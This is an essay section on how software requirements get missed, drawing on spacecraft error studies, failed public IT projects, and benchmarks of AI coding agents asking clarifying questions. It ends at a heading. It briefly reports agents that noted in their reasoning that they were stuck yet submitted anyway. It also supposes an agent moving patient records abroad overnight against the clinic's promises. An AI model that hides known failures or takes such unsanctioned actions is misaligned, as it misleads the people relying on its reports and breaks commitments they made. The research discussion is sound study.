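Testing can catch such gaps before they do any harm. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines errors that engineers found while testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, including 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The engineers caught these before the software went into use, but late in development, and Lutz wanted to know why they had lasted so long.

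She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that had produced it, and then to the weakness in the way people worked that had made the mistake likely. About half the faults were functions that existed but behaved wrongly. Others were operations that the program needed but lacked, often a check that incoming data was reasonable. Most faults of both kinds went back to someone failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Among the safety-related errors in recognising requirements, nearly half involved a requirement that nobody had identified, which is a smaller number than half of the 209.

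Faults where the software met other parts of the spacecraft, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, typically between the programmers and the systems engineers. Hardware behaved in ways that no document described, and programmers relied on assumptions instead. In many cases somebody on the project probably knew the missing fact, as the clinic's bookkeeper did. Lutz recommended informal conversation across teams as well as more formal specifications. Less dangerous errors arose more often in design, which suggests that missing requirements did more damage than a count of bugs would indicate.

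A decade later, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that no process can find every requirement early on. In complicated systems such as spacecraft, they write, engineers keep discovering requirements after deployment. If they are right, better conversations at the start would reduce the problem but not end it, and somebody would still have to notice new requirements once the system was running.

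### How common the problem is

NASA (2023) compiled 55 high-impact aerospace software failures and attributed 40% of the errors to missing code. That category covers missing requirements, missing capabilities and situations nobody had anticipated, so the share due to missing requirements alone is unknown. NASA placed only 18% of the incidents within the software discipline and attributed none to the choice of platform or tools, so better programming tools would not obviously have prevented many of them.

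This 40% doesn't confirm Lutz's "nearly half", because she studied errors that testers caught on two spacecraft, while NASA studied failures serious enough to be remembered. Neither figure measures how likely an ordinary booking system is to lack something its users need. The records behind such counts can also be incomplete. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who reviewed spacecraft accidents, found that several official reports implicated the software but didn't investigate how people had developed it. Without that investigation, nobody can tell whether a programmer ignored a requirement or never received it.

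### Whether AI would have done better

These histories don't show that people are better than AI at finding missing requirements, though the expense of missing one is sometimes given as a reason to keep people in charge. People settled the requirements on all of these projects and missed a great deal. Inexperience may explain some of this in London, where the project team had no real background in managing such work, but IBM and the Queensland government were both used to large computer systems. Inquiries also examine failures, so they are little guide to how often people succeed. One witness in Queensland, the chief information officer of another health provider, Mater, did describe a success. Queensland Health and IBM had allowed a month to define the scope of their system, whereas Mater, the witness said, had taken three years to define the scope of its new staff system.

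AI might have helped most where there was too much to read. A model could have gone through Queensland's awards, listed the pay rules and compared them with IBM's specification. The project also decided against a full parallel run, in which the old and new systems calculate pay for the same fortnight and someone compares the results. This can expose a rule that nobody has mentioned, if the old system applies it. It also produces many differences to explain, and coding agents could greatly reduce that work. Working out what "ML" meant would have been harder. An agent might have inferred it from past rosters and payments, or might have had to ask a ward manager.

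London and Queensland were both building new software, but the developers lacked knowledge held by people who had spent years running the old operation. This makes it harder to choose between the two views of where human judgement matters. The gaps opened in the first weeks, which fits the first view. But to close them, the developers needed to understand an established way of working, with its exceptions and habits, and according to the second view this is what makes mature systems hard.

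People had also warned of problems in both projects before the systems went live. In London, trials had shown months ahead that the software could not cope with crews who swapped vehicles, and unsuccessful bidders had questioned whether the radio system could carry the load. In Queensland, the test manager had put his warnings in writing. In both cases, the people with the authority to delay went ahead, under pressure from a deadline or from fear that the old system would collapse. An AI analyst might have warned them sooner and in more detail, but the same people would have decided whether to delay.

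## Can an AI agent find out what the client left unsaid?

The developers in London and Queensland could have learned a great deal from the ambulance crews and the payroll clerks, but mostly did not. A coding agent building the clinic's booking system would face the same choice. It could ask about the treatment rooms, or guess and start writing code. Researchers have measured what agents do in this situation and how much the answers help them. They usually remove information from a task and give the complete version to a second AI model, which plays the client.

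### A hundred commissions with a simulated client

The test closest to the clinic's commission is *SWE-Clar*, which appeared in October 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built its 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of them. Each client had paid at least US$4,000. For each job, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the client's first request and the recorded messages between client and freelancer, then listed the requirements that mattered for delivery, including some it inferred from context. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency. The team also replaced the clients' accounts and records with synthetic ones so that an agent could build and test the software on one machine.

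An agent starts with an incomplete request and a workspace containing some files and starter code. It looks through the workspace and questions the client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete list of requirements. A separate run of Luna reviews each reply before the agent sees it. The agent can ask any number of questions and decides when to stop.

The researchers then freeze everything the agent has learned and start two separate runs from that point. In one run, the agent builds the software without further contact and passes only if every acceptance test succeeds. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, and each answer earns full, half or no credit. There are 512 questions across the 100 tasks. The runs have to be separate because the agent would learn from a question such as "which cancellations qualify for a refund?" that refunds have conditions.

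GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, passing 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%, and the weakest model, GLM-5.3 Flash, passed 39%. The order at the top is uncertain because there were only 100 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Astra's pass rate runs from 58% to 76%.

Missing one requirement is enough to fail a task, and Astra's software met 88.5% of the individual requirements. If it had met each of five requirements independently with that probability, it would have passed only 0.885⁵ = 54% of tasks, so its failures must have clustered in certain tasks. The test does not allow the client to send unsatisfactory work back with a complaint, as a real client usually would.

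### How much the answers were worth

Li and colleagues also gave two of the models the same 100 tasks under three conditions: with no client contact, after asking questions as usual, and with the complete requirements from the start.

| | No contact | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
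| GPT-5.6 Luna, score on questions | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, score on questions | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

Luna's result rose from 6% to 49% when it asked questions, and to 75% when it had complete requirements. Asking therefore closed 62% of the gap (43 of 69 percentage points). Flash's result rose from 5% to 39% with asking and to 71% with complete requirements, so asking closed 52% of the gap (34 of 66 points).

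The first column shows that Luna's software met 37.5% of the individual requirements even when the agent had no contact with the client. The agent could work some of these out from the request and the files, and others were probably what any programmer would have done. But few jobs consisted only of such requirements, so hardly any of the finished programs were acceptable.

The last column helps separate failures caused by missing requirements from failures in building the software. Luna still failed 25 of the 100 tasks when it had every requirement in writing, and Flash failed 29. Better questions would not have prevented these failures, because the agent misread the requirements or wrote faulty code. Luna failed 51 tasks after asking questions, so about half of its failures came from requirements it had not found out and about half from building the software. The split is approximate, since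 a few tasks may have passed after questions but failed with full requirements. Luna and Flash are cheap models. Luna cost about ten cents a task, compared with $5.39 for Astra, and these results don't show how Astra's 33 failures would divide.

The agents missed information mostly because they stopped asking too soon, when they could have continued. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements hidden at the start, depending on the model. The agents inferred some of the rest, so their scores on the questions were higher than these percentages suggest.

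The models sometimes misunderstood requirements even after the client had disclosed them in full. They later described between 2.8% and 6.4% of these requirements wrongly, and another 2.4% to 14.9% incompletely. Sometimes an agent understood a requirement and still failed to build it. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for malformed historical data and return empty results for a valid but empty history. But its code first converted whatever it received into a list, which turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so the program never reported the error. Across the nine models, 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements had a correct explanation but failing code.

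### An unusually helpful client

The simulated client is in many ways better than a real one. It has the full list of requirements, has no reason to hide any of them, and never disagrees with a colleague. At the clinic, by contrast, that knowledge was spread among a manager, a receptionist, four practitioners and a bookkeeper. The simulated client also had a reviewer, which real clients don't, and the review made its replies more accurate. The reviewer sent back 561 of 4,418 replies. Of those 561, 46% changed from wrong to right, and another 7.5% were wrong both before and after. So even with the full list, the client got about 7% of its first drafts wrong, not counting any errors the reviewer missed.

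The client is less forthcoming than many people, though. Its instructions forbid it to volunteer new rules, and if an agent asks for the whole specification, the client must ask which part the agent wants to discuss. A receptionist asked to describe an ordinary morning might mention the slot she keeps for acute pain without knowing that it matters. This client would not reveal a rule by chance in that way, so the results could be worse than they would be with a talkative person.

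Li and colleagues started with 122 candidate jobs and kept those that an agent could complete locally and that acceptance tests could check. They excluded design-oriented work because it is hard to assess objectively. Clients probably find their wishes about design especially hard to put into words, so this selection may leave out some of the requirements that are hardest to elicit.

The test's most important limit is that every requirement either appeared in messages between a real client and a real freelancer or was obvious enough for a model to infer. A requirement the client didn't know about cannot appear. The list would never have included the clinic's limit on open bookings, which nobody knew it needed at first, or the receptionist's ability to hear which caller is in most pain. The test covers only requirements that a well-chosen question can bring out. It also doesn't show how agents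 compare with people, because no human freelancers took it.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used ten human participants to test a method for asking about ambiguous programming tasks. The researchers found that such trials could be very expensive and hard to reproduce, so they built a simulated user for the rest of their experiments. Most later tests have also used simulated users.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

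SWE-Clar instructed its agents to ask about missing details before building. People who give a coding agent a two-sentence request rarely tell it to do this, so it matters whether agents ask on their own.

Early results were poor. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real reports of problems in open-source Python projects and used a model to rewrite each as a vague summary. Agents then tried to fix the problems using the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user they could question. When the prompt required them to ask questions, their success rate rose by up to 74% relative to working from the summary alone. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, then performed 89% as well as it did with the full report.

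The agents seldom asked questions unless strongly encouraged to. In a second experiment, they received either a full report or a vague one, and the prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Sonnet 4 again did best, but it asked no questions on 44% of the vague reports. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, that fell to 18%, and Sonnet 4 asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, however the prompt was worded. Newer models have replaced all of those tested.

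The better models, which were the Claude Sonnet models, explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately when the prompt forced them to ask, and some of their questions were about details already in the files. An agent would similarly waste the clinic manager's time by asking her how the database stores a date.

The omission of the three treatment rooms was harder to notice than the vagueness of a summary, because the request for a booking system seemed complete without them. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this difficulty with gaps that mostly become apparent only once the work has begun. They prepared 300 tasks, half of them changes to real code bases and half database queries, and trained annotators planted three to five gaps in each. One task, for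 example, is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the database doesn't define how short a quick stop is. The agent can put questions to a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool returns the missing fact if the question is about one of the planted gaps, and otherwise replies only that the question is irrelevant.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the facts. When it had to decide for itself whether to ask, it solved 39.3%. On the code bases, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3% on the database tasks and from 67.3% to 1.3% on the code bases. Trinh and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models now have successors.

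The study's design explains part of this collapse. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and missing a single gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% of those in the code bases. Everyday work contains gaps that an agent can fill with a sensible guess, so the percentages of solved tasks are not success rates for ordinary jobs.

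The GPT models rarely detected a gap and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice a gap, but in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as problems of alignment with the task, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. On the code bases, all the models tended to fall back on common engineering practice, even where the project needed something else. This would be a danger at the clinic too, because most booking systems work well without counting rooms.

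Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for a question that identified a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. It became better at asking questions and solving the tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about code, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of likely gaps. Developers of larger models could use similar training, so agents may soon improve on the poor results of early 2026.

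Stronger reasoning alone does not seem to be enough. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, deleted one to three necessary facts from each of 419 programming puzzles and tested six models that are now out of date. The puzzles needed an average of 1.65 questions each, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29. Turning on its extended reasoning improved its code on puzzles with nothing deleted, but its score for asking questions stayed at 0.12 out of 1.

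That score is higher when useful questions come early. A question about a missing fact adds 1/log₂(i + 1), where i is its place in the conversation, which is 1 for the first question, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The total is then divided by the best total possible. If a puzzle lacks two facts and the model asks one useless question followed by two good ones, its total is 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13 out of a possible 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, a score of 0.69. By the published formula, the best possible total counts only as many questions as the model asked, so a model that asks one good question and stops gets full marks even if a second fact is missing. Even so, the highest average was 0.30, for DeepSeek-V3.2.

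The models' success depended heavily on the type of missing fact. Three of them asked about every missing rule on numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print. When a puzzle lacked a rule for comparing items or breaking ties, even the best model asked about it only 12.5% of the time. A tie-breaking rule can look like a technicality but still be what people care about, as it was for the two practitioners who each thought new patients should come to them first.

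### Choosing which questions to ask

An agent has to predict which answers would affect the software and which ones the clinic's manager can give. If it asked about everything to avoid all these failures, the manager would soon stop answering.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied both predictions using reports of software problems. They sorted the information in these reports into six categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions, then removed different combinations of categories. An agent attempted 700 of the resulting tasks without asking any questions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with full reports to 23.7% with incomplete ones.

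To estimate how much each category contributed, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A category's value is the improvement from adding it, averaged over every order in which the categories could be added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks with neither the error message nor the expected behaviour, 40% with only the error message, 30% with only the expected behaviour, and 44% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is 17. The expected behaviour adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the total improvement of 24 points.

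In the experiment, a statistical model predicted success from the categories present, and Shapley values measured how much each category contributed to the predictions. Error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the repair (0.098) and a description of the expected behaviour (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative. It also covers only repairs. An unwritten program produces no error messages, and the clinic's developer mostly has to find out what the expected behaviour is.

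The second prediction is about what people can answer. Someone who reports a fault can paste in an error message or name a version of Python, but probably does not know what order the program's internal components run in. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions that were both useful and answerable. An agent that used its questions solved 36.8% of 250 test tasks, compared with 35.6% for an agent that used GPT-5's questions, 22.4% for one that asked no questions and 41.6% for one given the full reports. The small model asked 3.0 questions per task, and GPT-5, which is also superseded, asked 5.1. Without answerability in the training, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. Even the fully trained model was often wrong about what the simulated user knew. Only about 37% of its questions, and of GPT-5's, were about something that was missing from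 the vague report and present in the full one.

Another way to judge a question is to check whether the answer would change the program. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a method based on this idea. A model generates as many questions as it can, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that don't concern the program's behaviour or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, most programs in each group give the same result and that result differs between the groups.

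At the clinic, one candidate question might be whether a booking needs a free room as well as a free practitioner. The shared inputs could include four patients who each want a different practitioner at ten o'clock. Programs that ignore rooms would accept all four bookings, while programs that count three rooms would refuse the last, so the question would be kept. A question about what to call the table of appointments would be dropped, because the answer would not change the bookings.

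Fang and colleagues tried the method on the 419 incomplete puzzles and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions each. Averaged over four models, 45% of its questions uncovered a missing fact, and it found 38% of all the missing facts. Its F1 score was 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the best earlier method. Three of the four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) have been superseded. The finished programs improved much less. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of them were correct, compared with 64.0% for the next best method, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 57.3% and 56.1%. This may be because a good programmer can often guess what a puzzle's author meant. The puzzles are also public, so the models may have seen the complete versions in training.

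The models were better at generating questions than at selecting the useful ones. After about four rounds, they had produced most of the questions the puzzles required, along with many useless ones. This result is less encouraging for the clinic than for the puzzles, where the missing fact is a sentence that somebody has deleted. The method can test a question about the clinic's rooms only if the model has thought to ask about them.

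The same group made a version for everyday use that leaves the questions until after the agent has written the code. It is an add-on to Anthropic's Claude Code and, like Wu's lists of implicit assumptions, it shows the decisions that the agent made without being asked to. In a trial on 40 small changes to open-source projects, the add-on reported 262 decisions. Of these, 116 came only from a separate run of the same model, which reviewed the code without reading the agent's account of its work. Only 2.9% of the decisions mentioned in Claude Code's ordinary reports came with an explanation of what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what it could have chosen instead. Of the decisions reported with the add-on, 46.3% came with all three.

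### AI in requirements interviews

The experiments described so far begin with a written request, but the clinic's developer had a conversation first. There is some evidence on how well AI does at that stage.

Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, compared requirements documents produced by a language model and by a human expert under limits on time and prompts. The model's documents tended to be more complete, and evaluators rated them as better aligned with what was wanted. The model was 720 times as fast and cost 0.06% as much. Evaluators also tended to assume that the documents they found better aligned were the human's work. Hymel and Johnson work for Crowdbotics, a software company. The tight time limits favoured whoever wrote faster, and the comparison didn't test what an expert could learn by spending a morning beside the receptionist,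 as an expert normally would.

AI can also work from interviews conducted by people. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, used twelve real interviews at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. Each lasted about an hour and was led by the company's staff. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now superseded, read the transcripts and extracted the requirements people had stated. At its best setting it found all of them, but 27% of the items it listed did not belong. The researchers then gave it a description of the company's software tools and asked it to infer requirements that nobody had stated.

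In one interview, an employee asked for a single place to see how the company's analysts were performing. The model also identified that team leaders spent two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls, and proposed software to transcribe and screen them. Two experts at eSentire, neither of whom was an author of the study, judged that on average 75% of such proposals would be useful or save time. This is good evidence that a model can infer an unstated need from a complaint. However, the proposals were all opportunities for automation, and an expert can find an idea useful even if the company didn't need it. There was also no way to count the unspoken requirements the model missed.

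In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o interview 33 people, mostly computer science students, who played the client. Some represented a ski resort, and the others represented a hair and nail salon that wanted software for appointments and staff schedules, a business similar to the clinic. With a three-sentence prompt, the model fully drew out 60.9% of the requirements in the scenarios and partly drew out another 12.8%. With a longer prompt that gave detailed guidance on interviewing, it made fewer mistakes in technique but drew out fewer requirements.

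Korn and colleagues compared those mistakes with the ones made in 18 earlier interviews by students who had been trained to avoid them, and found a similar number. They did not compare how many requirements the two groups drew out, and the human interviewers were not professional analysts. The people playing the client had just read a description of what they wanted. None of them had run a salon for ten years, so the study could not test whether the model would miss habits too familiar for a client to mention. GPT-4o is several generations old, and a current model would probably conduct a better interview, but the descriptions would still contain only 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the ski resort.

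The interviews showed one advantage and one weakness that could carry over to real clients. About 15% of the questions under the short prompt raised an idea the client had not mentioned, such as appointment reminders. When one interviewee could not say how a booking should work, the model described a complete scenario for them to react to. Such suggestions can help people recognise a need, but they occasionally steered the conversation. The weakness was that when interviewees seemed bored or short of time, the model ended the interview quickly and could skip its usual closing question about who else it should talk to. At the clinic, that question might have led it to the bookkeeper.

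## How much must be settled before the code is written

At some point the clinic's developer, or an agent in her place, has to stop asking questions and start building on what she knows. How much she should know by then depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do, and on whether she would learn the right answer sooner by asking or by building something.

The case for heavy human involvement at the start has three premises:

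1. Some early decisions shape everything built after them.
2. Reversing those decisions later is costly.
3. Making them well takes knowledge that no code contains.

If all three conditions hold for a decision, someone with the relevant knowledge should take part in it before the code is written. Early decisions vary considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

### Four early decisions

The clinic's data model is the best example. So much code came to depend on each appointment having one patient that adding the back-pain class meant rewriting a good part of the program and converting every stored appointment. The developer couldn't have learned from the code that such a class might be added, but one of the owners could perhaps have warned her. If she had known only that the clinic might one day treat several people together, she could have let an appointment hold a list of patients,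 with a little extra code.

Other knowledge about data models is easier to find. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes an application that two people built by prompting an AI model in plain language. One wrote most of the specification and the prompts, and the other added only technical rules about relational databases and Microsoft Access. Textbooks cover such rules, so a current model was probably trained on most of them, but it still has to be told the owner's plans.

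A public interface fits the premises less well. Suppose an insurer wants its own app to book appointments at the clinic. The developer publishes a description of the requests the app may send and the replies it will get. Once the insurer's programmers have written code around that description, the clinic can't change the replies without breaking software it doesn't own. But the interface need not shape the clinic's own program, because a thin layer of code can translate between the two. The developer can also wait to design the interface until an outsider is about to rely on it, which may be years after the first line of code. By then she will know more about what insurers want.

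A security boundary is a point where the program checks who is asking for data before releasing it. If the developer puts the check next to the stored records, every page added later goes through it. If she puts a separate check in each page, somebody will eventually forget one. An agent could easily move the checks later, but by then a stranger might have read a patient's treatment notes, and that can't be undone. Programmers commonly know where to put such checks, but whether the receptionist may read treatment notes depends on the clinic and the law.

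The choice of programming language affects every line of code, so the first premise holds completely. The second held until recently, because moving a mature program to another language could take about as much work as writing it again. Agents can now do much of the translation, and a tester can check the result by sending the same bookings to both versions and comparing what they do. The knowledge needed to choose a language is also mostly public, such as which languages have good libraries for sending text messages. But some of it is local. For example, the only nearby programmer willing to maintain the clinic's system might know only Python.

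### The cost of fixing mistakes late

Well-known figures support the second premise. The engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that mistakes cost more to fix the longer they stay in a system. In 1988, Boehm and Philip Papaccio reported that mistakes in requirements could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once the software was in use as they did close to the point where they arose. That was the highest ratio McConnell (2001) had seen in print when he wrote *An Ounce of Prevention*. His explanation for the rising cost is that changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

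Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems seemed closer to five to one. They also found that good architecture reduces the ratio in large critical systems by confining most fixes to small parts of the program. The clinic's booking system is small, so by Boehm's figures a late fix would typically cost about five times as much as an early one.

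Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the origin of the belief that requirements errors cost more to fix the later they are fixed. Nearly every citation they found led back to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related works. The book's cost curve used data from large systems of the late 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and the individual data points are not available. Later reports disagree. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM gave late-to-early ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, without raw data, while at NASA's Johnson Space Center certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Still, when Menzies and colleagues asked 16 practitioners whether requirements errors are the most expensive to fix in production and the cheapest to fix early, the median answer was the strongest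 agreement available.

They then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014 by comparing the time people took to resolve each issue with the number of phases between its introduction and its removal. In the vast majority of their results, the time did not rise significantly with delay.

Their demanding definition of the effect required a fix to take longer in a later phase than in all the earlier phases combined. If a fix took one hour in design, two in coding and three in testing, the threefold rise would not count, because three is not more than one plus two. But most of their results showed no significant rise of any size, so the definition alone can't explain the finding.

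The choice of projects is a more serious limit. All 171 used the Team Software Process, a method developed by the employer of two of the four researchers. Menzies and colleagues argue that the process mainly helps teams to record their work and could not have removed such a widespread problem. But Boehm and Basili wrote that, together with a companion method for individual programmers, it could reduce defects tenfold or more in organisations of modest maturity. If they were right, the 171 teams may have been unusually good at avoiding the mistakes that become expensive.

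Both sets of findings could be correct. Boehm and Basili also report that about 80% of avoidable rework comes from 20% of the defects, and they name hastily specified requirements and late provision for unusual cases as major sources. Ordinary late fixes might therefore take little more work than early ones, while a few take much more. At the clinic, adding the limit of three treatment rooms takes an afternoon in any year, but changing the assumption that each appointment has one patient takes more work with every function that depends on it. Developers can therefore predict the work of a late change better by asking how much else will depend on the decision than by considering lateness alone.

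### What cheap rewriting leaves expensive

AI reduces much of the work that McConnell described, because an agent can change hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and the documentation in one task. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* states that writing code is no longer the most expensive part of development. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in this view, but the change also fits an older trend. Menzies and colleagues suggested that the penalty for late fixes might have faded because modern tools make existing code easier to restructure than it was in the punch-card era.

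An agent can rewrite the clinic's code for the back-pain class and convert the old appointments to the new format, but it can't recover information that nobody stored. Suppose the program overwrites the old time whenever a patient moves an appointment. Three years later, the manager wants to know whether patients who move an appointment twice tend to miss it. The agent can start keeping a history that day, but the manager will have to wait months for an answer. The developer could avoid this by recording everything from the start, but privacy law in many countries restricts collecting personal data without a purpose. So somebody has to think early about what the clinic will want to know.

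The agent also can't make people outside the clinic change their software. After the clinic rewrites its program, the insurer's software still uses the old interface. The usual remedy is to run the old and new interfaces side by side until everyone has switched. Agents make this less work, but the insurer's programmers may not switch until next year.

Legal commitments work in a similar way. The clinic may have told patients that their records will stay in the country, or signed a three-year contract with the company that hosts the system. If an agent moved all the records to a foreign server overnight, the clinic would have broken its promise to patients, even if the move had no technical faults.

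Most of these obstacles appear when the software goes into use. Before the first real patient books, the developer can discard the program and have an agent write another, with no records to convert and no insurer to warn. Easy rewriting therefore makes the second premise false for many decisions before release, but for far fewer afterwards. This difference is a reason to think hard before release, which is a weaker demand than settling everything before anyone writes code.

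### Finding requirements by building

On the rival view, a long period of questions before any code is largely wasted, because people discover what they need by using something. In their classic paper *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that no real project moves in an orderly way from requirements to design to code. Clients don't know exactly what they want, as Brooks also held, and they can't tell developers everything they do know. Many other facts emerge only during implementation, and some force developers to go back on earlier decisions.

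Parnas and Clements recommended that developers still produce the documents an orderly process would have produced, and correct them as the project goes along, so that later readers can understand the system without following every mistake made along the way. Their argument therefore supports writing a specification but not treating the first version as final.

Even Boehm and Basili, the best-known advocates of early fixes, considered some rework unavoidable. They estimated that projects spent 40% to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, but they also wrote that systems people use directly turn out better when requirements emerge from trial versions and shared learning. They didn't want developers to discourage useful changes by calling them avoidable defects.

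AI strengthens the rival view by making trial versions so quick to build. The clinic's developer could show the receptionist three booking pages in one afternoon and watch her use them. Thoughtworks' *How agentic AI is reshaping software implementation* describes a project in which nobody wrote a formal specification. People stated their requirements in ordinary messages, as they would to a colleague, and each round of writing, running and repairing the code took minutes. The account shows that the method can produce working software, but it does not compare the method with any other, and Thoughtworks is a consultancy that sells such work.

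Hultberg (2026), a product manager who has built seven or eight web applications with AI, takes a middle position in *Building with Claude Code (without touching the keyboard much)*. After reading about a project that began with a 68-page architecture document, he found the approach a bit too close to "waterfall", the practice of finishing each stage of development before starting the next. He prefers a short specification, and has AI reviewers check its security and architecture before any code changes. However, he would not feel comfortable launching a service for many outside users on his own.

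That limit points to a weakness in relying on trial versions, which are good at bringing out requirements about screens and everyday rules but leave the foundations mostly out of sight. The receptionist will notice if a page offers Christmas Day, but not that the program can store only one patient per appointment, since every appointment in the demonstration has one patient. She also won't see that each page has its own security check. To test the data model with a trial version, the developer would have to ask the staff for the most unusual week they can remember and try to enter it.

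### Specifications written for agents

Some developers have responded to coding agents by writing more down first. In specification-first development, people work out a written specification with an AI model, and an agent then generates the code from it. GitHub's Spec Kit provides commands for this. Microsoft lists Spec Kit's seven stages as constitution, specify, clarify, plan, tasks, analyze and implement.

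For the clinic, the constitution would hold standing rules, such as never sending health details by text message. In the next two stages, the developer would describe online booking, and the model would ask about whatever seemed unclear. The model would then write a technical plan, divide it into tasks, check that the documents are consistent, and write the code. Each stage saves its results in text files, so the work can stop and resume without losing earlier decisions. Amazon's code editor, Kiro, similarly moves from requirements to a design to a list of tasks. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* (Zhang, 2026) describes a method from Thoughtworks that keeps the prompts under version control with the code.

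One important difference from waterfall is that the model can rewrite the documents in minutes when somebody changes their mind. Hultberg notes that writing documentation now takes people almost no time. Reading it still takes time, so a clinic manager who receives 68 pages may approve them without noticing the sentence that assumes one patient per appointment.

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) reports a small controlled study by a supporter of spec-driven development. Five reviewers, each with three to ten years of experience, looked for places where two versions of AI-written banking software departed from their intended behaviour. One version had eleven such faults and the other had ten. Each reviewer checked one version with a full specification, including 20 numbered rules, and the other with only a description of the program's public functions. They could not run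 the code or use AI.

| | With specification | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a specific rule | 81% | 0% |
| Time per review | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The specification made almost no difference to how many faults reviewers found, and it nearly doubled the time they took. It did let them identify which rule a fault had broken. Reviewers without the specification scored zero on this because they had no rules to cite, but they repeatedly wrote that they "could not tell whether the behavior was intended". The same problem arises in practice when someone comes across the clinic's unexplained Thursday rule.

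Five reviewers is a very small sample. The study reports a p-value of 0.043 for the differences in time and in findings tied to a rule, the lowest its test could produce with that sample. That value matches a common approximation of the test. The exact version can't give a value below 2/2⁵ = 0.0625 for five pairs, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A repetition with 90 reviews by three AI models showed the same pattern. The models found 37.6% of the faults with the specification and 37.7% without it.

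In the study's coding experiments, a weak model had a pass rate of 23.8% on the banking service, whether it wrote the code directly or wrote a specification and the code from one prompt. The rate rose to 45% when it wrote the specification first and then built from it in a fresh session. There were only four runs, and the fresh session may have helped regardless of the specification. On ten simpler tasks, two strong models passed 59% of the time when they went straight to code and 92% when they wrote a specification first. But they passed 95% of the time when they reasoned about unusual cases first without writing a specification, so most of the apparent benefit came from thinking before coding.

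On the banking service, a strong model gained only about two points from the specification, while the weaker one gained about 21. Better models may therefore need specifications less for writing code, but people would still need a record of what they had agreed to. None of these experiments tested whether the specification was right, and a review against it would not reveal a gap such as the three treatment rooms.

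### When requirements come up

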